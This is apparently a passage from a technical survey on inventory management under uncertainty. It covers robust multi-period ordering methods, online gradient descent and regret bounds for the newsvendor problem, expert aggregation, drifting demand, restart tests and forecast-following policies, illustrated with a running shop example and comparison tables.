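Demand for many products isn't independent over time, because a strong month is often followed by another. Xin and Goldberg later studied demand that is a martingale, where the expected demand in the next period always equals demand in the current one. The seller knows the initial mean and the range. *Robust Optimization Approaches in Inventory Management* reports that they found a closed-form policy and the least favourable distribution. The ambiguity set accounts for past demand from the start, so the backward calculation is exact and at least one optimal plan remains optimal in later periods.

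A seller who starts with no stock has a higher worst-case cost if demand is independent from week to week, but for some other starting stocks the worst-case cost is higher if demand is a martingale. Suppose a shop has 300 units, ten weeks to go, and weekly demand that averages 100 and stays between 0 and 200. If demand is independent, the excess soon sells, and the worst-case total is about 1,200. If demand is a martingale, it could be equally likely to fall to zero or rise to 200 in the first week and then stay there. Once demand is zero it can't recover, because any chance of a later sale would raise its average above zero. The shop then pays 3,000 to hold its stock for ten weeks. If demand rises to 200, the shop pays only 100, so the average cost is 1,550.

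### Costs and computing times

*Robust Optimization Approaches in Inventory Management* compares 14 multi-period methods in its second part, using results from the original papers. According to the survey, these papers used different assumptions and test problems, and researchers are more likely to publish favourable results. Most figures come from researchers testing their own method against older ones, so they are a better guide to the size of possible gains than to how the methods rank.

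The robust plans help most when a seller assumes the wrong demand distribution. In Bertsimas and Thiele's tests, the robust plans cost up to 13% less than plans from dynamic programming (the backward calculation with a single assumed distribution) when actual demand followed a different distribution.

Which robust method does best depends on the critical ratio. Mamani and colleagues found that their closed-form orders did better than Bertsimas and Thiele's above a ratio of about 0.75, and that the advantage grew with the ratio. Their advantage over the linear rules of Bertsimas and colleagues shrank as the ratio rose, and the linear rules did better above about 0.88. At the shop's ratio of 0.8, the closed-form orders would be the best of the three.

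Calculating the worst case over whole sequences rather than week by week also lowers costs. An approximation by Ardestani-Jaafari and Delage (2016) produced orders with a worst-case cost up to 17% lower than Bertsimas and Thiele's. Another, by Rodrigues, Agra and colleagues (2021), was up to 9% cheaper and solved 30-period problems in under 100 seconds.

Computing speed matters most for linear rules, because the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of periods. Bandi, Han and Nohadani (2019) divide the horizon into blocks and let each order respond only to demand within its own block and to the stock carried into that block. Their method solved a 20-period problem in 0.29 seconds, compared with 1,388 seconds for the full linear rule. Its worst-case profit was also higher, by 15% on average for uncorrelated demand and 24% for correlated demand.

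Fixed charges per order slow everything down, because the seller must also decide in which periods to order at all. Solyalı, Cordeau and Laporte (2016) rewrote the problem so that each order is split by the period whose demand it will serve. This moves the uncertainty out of the constraints and into the cost. They compared their version with four older models on problems with 50 periods:

| Model | Share of problems solved to optimality | Time |
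|---|---|---|
| Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) | 50% | 4,317 seconds |
| Bertsimas and Thiele (2006) | 50% | 3,913 seconds |
| Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues (2004) | None | 7,200 seconds |
| See and Sim (2010) | None | 7,200 seconds |
| Solyalı, Cordeau and Laporte (2016) | All | 0.8 seconds |

Their orders also cost less than those of the older models, though the survey reports no cost comparison with See and Sim. A seller can re-solve any of these models every period and place only the first order. This avoids time inconsistency but multiplies the computing time by the number of periods, so a model that solves in under a second is much more practical than one that takes an hour.

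Almost all of this work minimises worst-case cost. The survey found little on minimax regret over many periods, because stock or shortages carried over from earlier periods make regret much harder to calculate.

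## Learning and ordering at the same time

A seller of bread or cut flowers has no stock to carry over, but its orders are still connected because each day's demand is evidence about the next day's. Suppose the shop in the running example again sells such a product, with an underage cost of 40 and an overage cost of 10. It orders every morning, and by evening it knows how many customers came, including those who left with nothing.

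### Two benchmarks

A seller can measure cumulative regret against the best fixed order or, as dynamic regret, against each day's own best order.

The best fixed order can cost far more than the best order for each day. Suppose demand is 60 a day for 50 days and then 140 a day for another 50. The best fixed order is 140, which costs 40,000 in total, all of it from leftovers in the first half. Ordering exactly what is demanded each day costs nothing. A method could therefore match the best fixed order and still lose 400 a day on average.

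When demand is random, no seller could order exactly the right amount each day. In *The Nonstationary Newsvendor with (and without) Predictions*, An, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore use as their benchmark the orders of a seller who knows each day's distribution but not its demand. If the distribution never changes, that seller orders the same amount every day and the two benchmarks are nearly the same. For this steady case, Lyu and colleagues showed that the regret of the empirical order can grow as slowly as log T.

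### Adjusting the order after each day

The simplest method needs no record of past demand. As in Huh and Rusmevichientong's rule for hidden demand, the order rises by the step size times c_u after a stockout and falls by the step size times c_o after leftovers. If the new order would fall outside the range the shop considers possible, the shop orders the nearer end of that range. This method is called online gradient descent, and according to the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), Zinkevich introduced it.

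With a step size of 0.5, a stockout adds 20 units and leftovers remove 5. Here are five days, starting from an order of 100:

| Day | Order | Demand | Result | Cost | Next order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 left | 100 | 95 |
| 2 | 95 | 140 | 45 short | 1,800 | 115 |
| 3 | 115 | 70 | 45 left | 450 | 110 |
| 4 | 110 | 125 | 15 short | 600 | 130 |
| 5 | 130 | 105 | 25 left | 250 | 125 |

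The total cost is 3,200. The best fixed order in hindsight, 125, would have cost 1,700, so the cumulative regret is 1,500. Most of the regret comes from day 2, when the order was still low.

The size of a miss doesn't affect the adjustment, so a shortage of 1 and a shortage of 60 both add 20 units. A single unusual day therefore has little effect on the order, but the method can take several days to catch up after a large change. In the example where demand jumps from 60 to 140, the order takes four days to catch up. The shop still pays 16,250 over the 100 days, less than half the cost of the best fixed order.

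### Why regret grows no faster than √T

Write q for today's order, q′ for tomorrow's, s for the step size and u for any fixed order that serves as the benchmark. Let g be the slope of the cost at q, which is −40 after a stockout and 10 after leftovers. Then q′ = q − s·g, and squaring the distance to u gives

(q′ − u)² = (q − u)² − 2s·g·(q − u) + s²·g²

The cost is convex, so it always lies on or above the straight line that touches it at q. Today's cost therefore exceeds the cost of ordering u by at most g·(q − u). Rearranging the equation gives

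extra cost today ≤ [(q − u)² − (q′ − u)²]/(2s) + s·g²/2

Adding up over T days cancels all the squared distances except the first and the last. Dropping the last one, which can only help, leaves

cumulative regret ≤ (first order − u)²/(2s) + s·(sum of g²)/2

In the five-day example, u is 125 and the two terms are 625 and 875. They add up to exactly 1,500 because an order of 125 and the shop's own order are never on opposite sides of demand.

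A larger step moves the order towards u faster but makes it swing more once it gets there. If the shop starts at 100 and knows that the best order is between 0 and 200, its starting order is at most 100 away from u. A step of 2.5/√T balances the two terms and gives a regret of at most 4,000·√T. If the shop does not know T in advance, it can shrink the step each day. The textbook's version of this has a regret of at most 1.5·G·R·√T, where G is the steepest slope and R is the width of the range. For the shop, this bound is 12,000·√T.

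The proof doesn't use probabilities, so demand could follow a trend, depend on yesterday's demand, or even be set by a rival to hurt the shop, as long as the best order stays in the range. *Adaptive, Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Strongly Monotone and Exp-Concave Games* (2023) uses this to drop the usual assumption that demand is independent from day to day for a retailer with lost sales. *Online Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2025) extends the same inequality to noisy slopes with occasional extreme errors. The newsvendor problem doesn't need that extension, since its slope is always −40 or 10, however extreme the demand.

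A guarantee that covers every demand sequence is loose for ordinary ones. Over 100 days, the step size is 0.25 and the guarantee limits the extra cost to 400 a day. If demand is normally distributed with the usual mean and standard deviation, the extra cost is only about 25 a day once the order has settled around 134.

A version of the method also works when stock carries over. In *Optimal Hidden-Target Learning for Online Inventory Optimization on General Convex Sets*, Pineci and Xu (2026) let the seller adjust a target as described here and order as close to it as leftover stock allows. With one product, leftovers rarely get in the way. With a step of 0.1, the target falls by at most 1 unit a day, so stock exceeds the target only after a day with less than one unit of demand. Leftovers are a bigger problem when many products share limited space. If μ is, roughly, the chance that every product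 sells a worthwhile amount in a period, the earlier regret limit for general stock constraints grew like √T/μ. Pineci and Xu improve this to √(T/μ) and prove that no method can do better. If all the products sell together in only one period in a hundred, the regret limit rises tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

### Combining several ordering rules

The best fixed order is a weak benchmark for a shop whose demand rises every Saturday. *Weak aggregating algorithm for the distribution-free perishable inventory problem* (Levina, Levin and colleagues, 2010) compares the seller with the best of a family of stocking rules, which may depend on the date. Each rule is an "expert" that recommends an order every day. The seller orders a weighted average of the recommendations, with more weight on rules that would have cost less so far.

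Suppose the shop has three experts, which always recommend 100, 130 and 160. On the five days above they would have cost 3,200, 1,700 and 2,700. The weights shrink exponentially with total cost, as in the parent method that the slides *AA for Packs* set out:

weight = e^(−rate × total cost so far)

At a rate of 0.001, the experts' shares of the total weight are 14%, 63% and 23%, so the next order, the weighted average of their orders, is about 133. Because the cost is convex, this order never costs more than the weighted average of the experts' costs.

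Kalnishkan and Vyugin, in *The Weak Aggregating Algorithm and Weak Mixability*, proved that this type of method loses at most a constant times √T more than the best expert when costs are bounded. Levina and colleagues extended the analysis from a finite list of experts to a continuous family of rules. In the long run, their method performs as well on average as the best rule in the family, whatever the demand. The guarantee is therefore much stronger for a family that includes separate Saturday orders than for one with only fixed orders, and it is weak if every rule in the family is poor.

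Lugosi and colleagues strengthen the benchmark in another way, for a seller who sees only sales. They compare the seller with the best sequence of orders that changes at most a given number of times, and call the difference tracking regret. Allowing one change is enough to remove the whole 40,000 in the example above. The published version of their work, *On the Hardness of Learning from Censored and Nonstationary Demand*, reports that their rule beat methods designed for steady demand when demand had trends, seasonal patterns and changing noise.

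### Demand that drifts

Dynamic regret matters most when demand drifts, because any fixed order eventually becomes wrong. Old records then mislead the seller, while recent ones are few. Keskin, Min and Song, in *The Nonstationary Newsvendor*, model demand as

demand on day t = level on day t + random shock

The seller sees only the sum of the demand level and the shocks. The policies track the level and allow for the shocks in two estimation stages that use only past demand. In case studies with real data, they saved more than 20% compared with rules widely used for perishable goods and nurse staffing.

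A common way to track the level of demand is to average only the last n days. Suppose the shop's mean demand rises by 1 unit a day, its standard deviation stays at 40, and the shop knows that demand is normal around the mean. The extra cost is about 60 a day with a 5-day window, because the average is noisy. It falls to 33 with 14 days, then rises to 140 with 50 days because the average lags behind demand.

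The best window depends on how much demand drifts. To measure drift, An and colleagues pick the subset of days that gives the largest sum of squared changes in mean demand from each chosen day to the next. A mean that climbs from 100 to 140 in four steps of 10 has a drift of 40², or 1,600. A mean that alternates between 100 and 90 over the same days has a drift of 4 × 10², or 400. A steady trend produces more drift because it takes the mean further from its old level.

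They then write the total drift over T days as T^v, where v is between 0 and 1. With a window of n days, noise adds an error of about T/√n over the whole period, and drift adds about √(T·n·T^v). The two are equal when

n = T^((1−v)/2)

and the regret then grows like T^((3+v)/4). An and colleagues prove that no policy has a slower rate, even if it knows v. Keskin and colleagues obtain a slower rate under stronger assumptions:

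| Demand | Demand and orders both continuous | General case |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | log T | √T |
| Drifting | T^((1+v)/2) | T^((3+v)/4) |

When v is 1, regret grows in proportion to T in both columns, which makes the guarantee uninformative. Any lasting trend or seasonal pattern raises v to 1. The seller should therefore estimate these patterns and subtract them first, so that only the estimation errors count as drift.

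A seller rarely knows v, so An and colleagues' policy starts with the longest window, compares its estimates with those of shorter windows, and switches to a shorter one if the total difference becomes too large to be noise. Its regret is the same as when v is known, apart from logarithmic factors. *From Contextual Data to Newsvendor Decisions* (2023) examines how many recent records to use for a single order, and finds that the number that is best in the worst case is also about right for other demand distributions.

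### Discarding old records after a change

Some changes are sudden, such as a new competitor opening next door. *Learning When to Restart* deals with sudden and gradual changes by testing whether demand is still the same. The seller uses the empirical order on all N records since the last restart. Each day it also compares the distribution of those records with that of every recent stretch of n days. If the share of demands at or below some level differs by more than

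2·√(L/N) + 2·√(L/n), where L = ln(2T²/δ)

the seller throws away the records and starts again. Here δ is the accepted risk of error.

The regret grows like √(S·T) if the distribution changes at most S times, or like V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) if its changes add up to at most V in total variation, which is half the variation distance used earlier. Both rates omit logarithmic factors, and matching lower bounds show that no method can do better. The seller doesn't need to know S or V. A seller that sees only sales can achieve the same rates by always ordering the largest quantity it has not yet ruled out, because it then sees demand up to every quantity still under consideration.

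With the constants from the proof and δ at 5%, the shop would need more than three years of daily records before the test could trigger a restart, even if demand changed completely. A seller who wants to respond within a season would have to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. The method still outperformed several alternatives, including Keskin and colleagues' method, on records of emergency-department staffing and demand for Covid-19 tests.

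### Forecasts of unknown accuracy

Most firms that face drifting demand use a forecast, which can be much better or much worse than a recent average. An and colleagues assume that the seller receives a forecast of mean demand each day, from any source, with no guarantee of accuracy. They write the total absolute error over T days as T^a. Trusting the forecasts gives a regret that grows like T^a, so they beat the window if a is below (3+v)/4, the window's regret exponent. But the seller doesn't know a, because it never sees the true means.

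Their policy uses the window average as a stand-in for the true mean:

1. Follow the forecast from the start.
2. Each day, also compute the average of the last T^((1−v)/2) demands.
3. Add the absolute difference between the forecast and this average to a running total.
4. When the total passes a limit proportional to T^((3+v)/4), up to a logarithmic factor, abandon the forecasts for good and use the window.

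The limit has to be high because the average is noisy. If the shop's demand is steady, even a perfect forecast differs from a 14-day average by about 8.5 units a day, or 850 over 100 days. A forecast that is always 20 units too high differs by about 20 a day. With a limit of 1,000, the shop would drop the bad forecast after about 50 days and would usually keep the perfect one.

If the forecasts are good, the total stays under the limit and the seller keeps using them. If they are bad, the seller drops them before they have cost much more than the window would have. The regret therefore grows at the slower of the two rates, T^a and T^((3+v)/4), apart from a logarithmic factor, and no policy can improve on this rate even if the seller knows a and v.

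This result requires the seller to know v. If the seller knows neither v nor a, no policy can guarantee better than the faster-growing of the two rates, which the seller could achieve by picking either method blindly. A large gap between the forecast and the average could mean that the forecast is wrong, or that demand has moved and the average has not caught up. Without a limit on drift, the seller cannot tell which.

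An and colleagues tested the policy on customer counts at 1,115 Rossmann drug stores, traffic to Wikipedia in nine languages and visitors to 185 Japanese restaurants. The forecasts came from methods such as exponential smoothing and machine learning. At one drug store, ignoring the forecasts cost $28,303 and following them cost $14,454. The policy followed them throughout, so it also cost $14,454. At another store, ignoring them cost $23,460, following them cost $35,600 and the policy cost $23,899.

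The researchers score each case by where the policy's cost falls between the costs of the two simple approaches, with 0% for the cheaper and 100% for the more expensive. The last two columns combine the researchers' averages with the number of cases of each kind.

| Data | Cases where forecasts were cheaper | Score in those cases | Score in the other cases | Overall score | Score of the better simple approach |
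|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossmann | 17% | 26% | 28% | 28% | 17% (always ignore) |
| Wikipedia | 18% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 18% (always ignore) |
| Restaurants | 64% | 10% | 39% | 20% | 36% (always follow) |

(For the restaurants, the paper's text gives the 64% to the cases where ignoring forecasts was cheaper, but its charts show the reverse.)

The policy always scored above 50%, the score of a coin toss. But at Rossmann, a manager who ignored every forecast would have scored better on average. The score counts all cases equally, and the policy did worst when the two approaches cost almost the same, so the gap in money is probably smaller. The manager would also have had to know beforehand that the forecasts were usually poor.

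### Total regret or the cost of one order

Online methods and ambiguity sets both protect against the worst case, but they limit different costs. Scarf's rule limits the expected cost of a single order, to 800 for the shop, from the first day. Online gradient descent limits how far the total cost over many days can exceed that of a benchmark. It doesn't require a mean or standard deviation, but it needs many days.

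The table shows when the online limit becomes the tighter one, assuming that demand turns out to be normally distributed and the best fixed order therefore costs 560 a day.

| Days | Scarf's limit per day | Online limit, best order between 0 and 200 | Online limit, best order between 80 and 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 4,560 | 2,560 |
| 30 | 800 | 1,290 | 925 |
| 100 | 800 | 960 | 760 |
| 365 | 800 | 769 | 665 |
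| 1,000 | 800 | 686 | 623 |

The last column combines the two approaches. If the shop knows that its mean demand is 100 and its mean absolute deviation is 32, the best order lies between 80 and 180. Starting at 130, which is both the middle of that interval and Scarf's order, halves the regret limit, so the online limit falls below 800 after about 70 days instead of 280. Facts about demand are most useful at the start, before the shop has learned much.

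Scarf's rule does not correct errors in the mean and standard deviation it is given. If the shop believes the standard deviation is 40 when it is really 80, it will keep ordering 130. The online method moves its order towards the right level. However, its limit is relative to the cost of the best order, so if demand becomes more variable and the best order costs twice as much, the limit rises too.

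Levina and colleagues make a similar distinction. They point to the min-max approach for a seller with one selling period, while a seller with many periods can learn and adapt. A buyer of winter coats who orders once a year, or a firm launching a product, needs the guarantee for a single order. A bakery, a newsagent or a hospital that sets its staffing every day can use an online method, preferably one with a window or restarts if demand drifts.

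The online method suits a seller who orders daily only if the seller can also absorb a few expensive days while learning demand. When demand jumps from 60 to 140 in the example above, the method costs 5,600 in four days. That is a small sum over a year, but limiting the yearly total is the wrong goal for a blood bank, where c_u stands for patients who go without.
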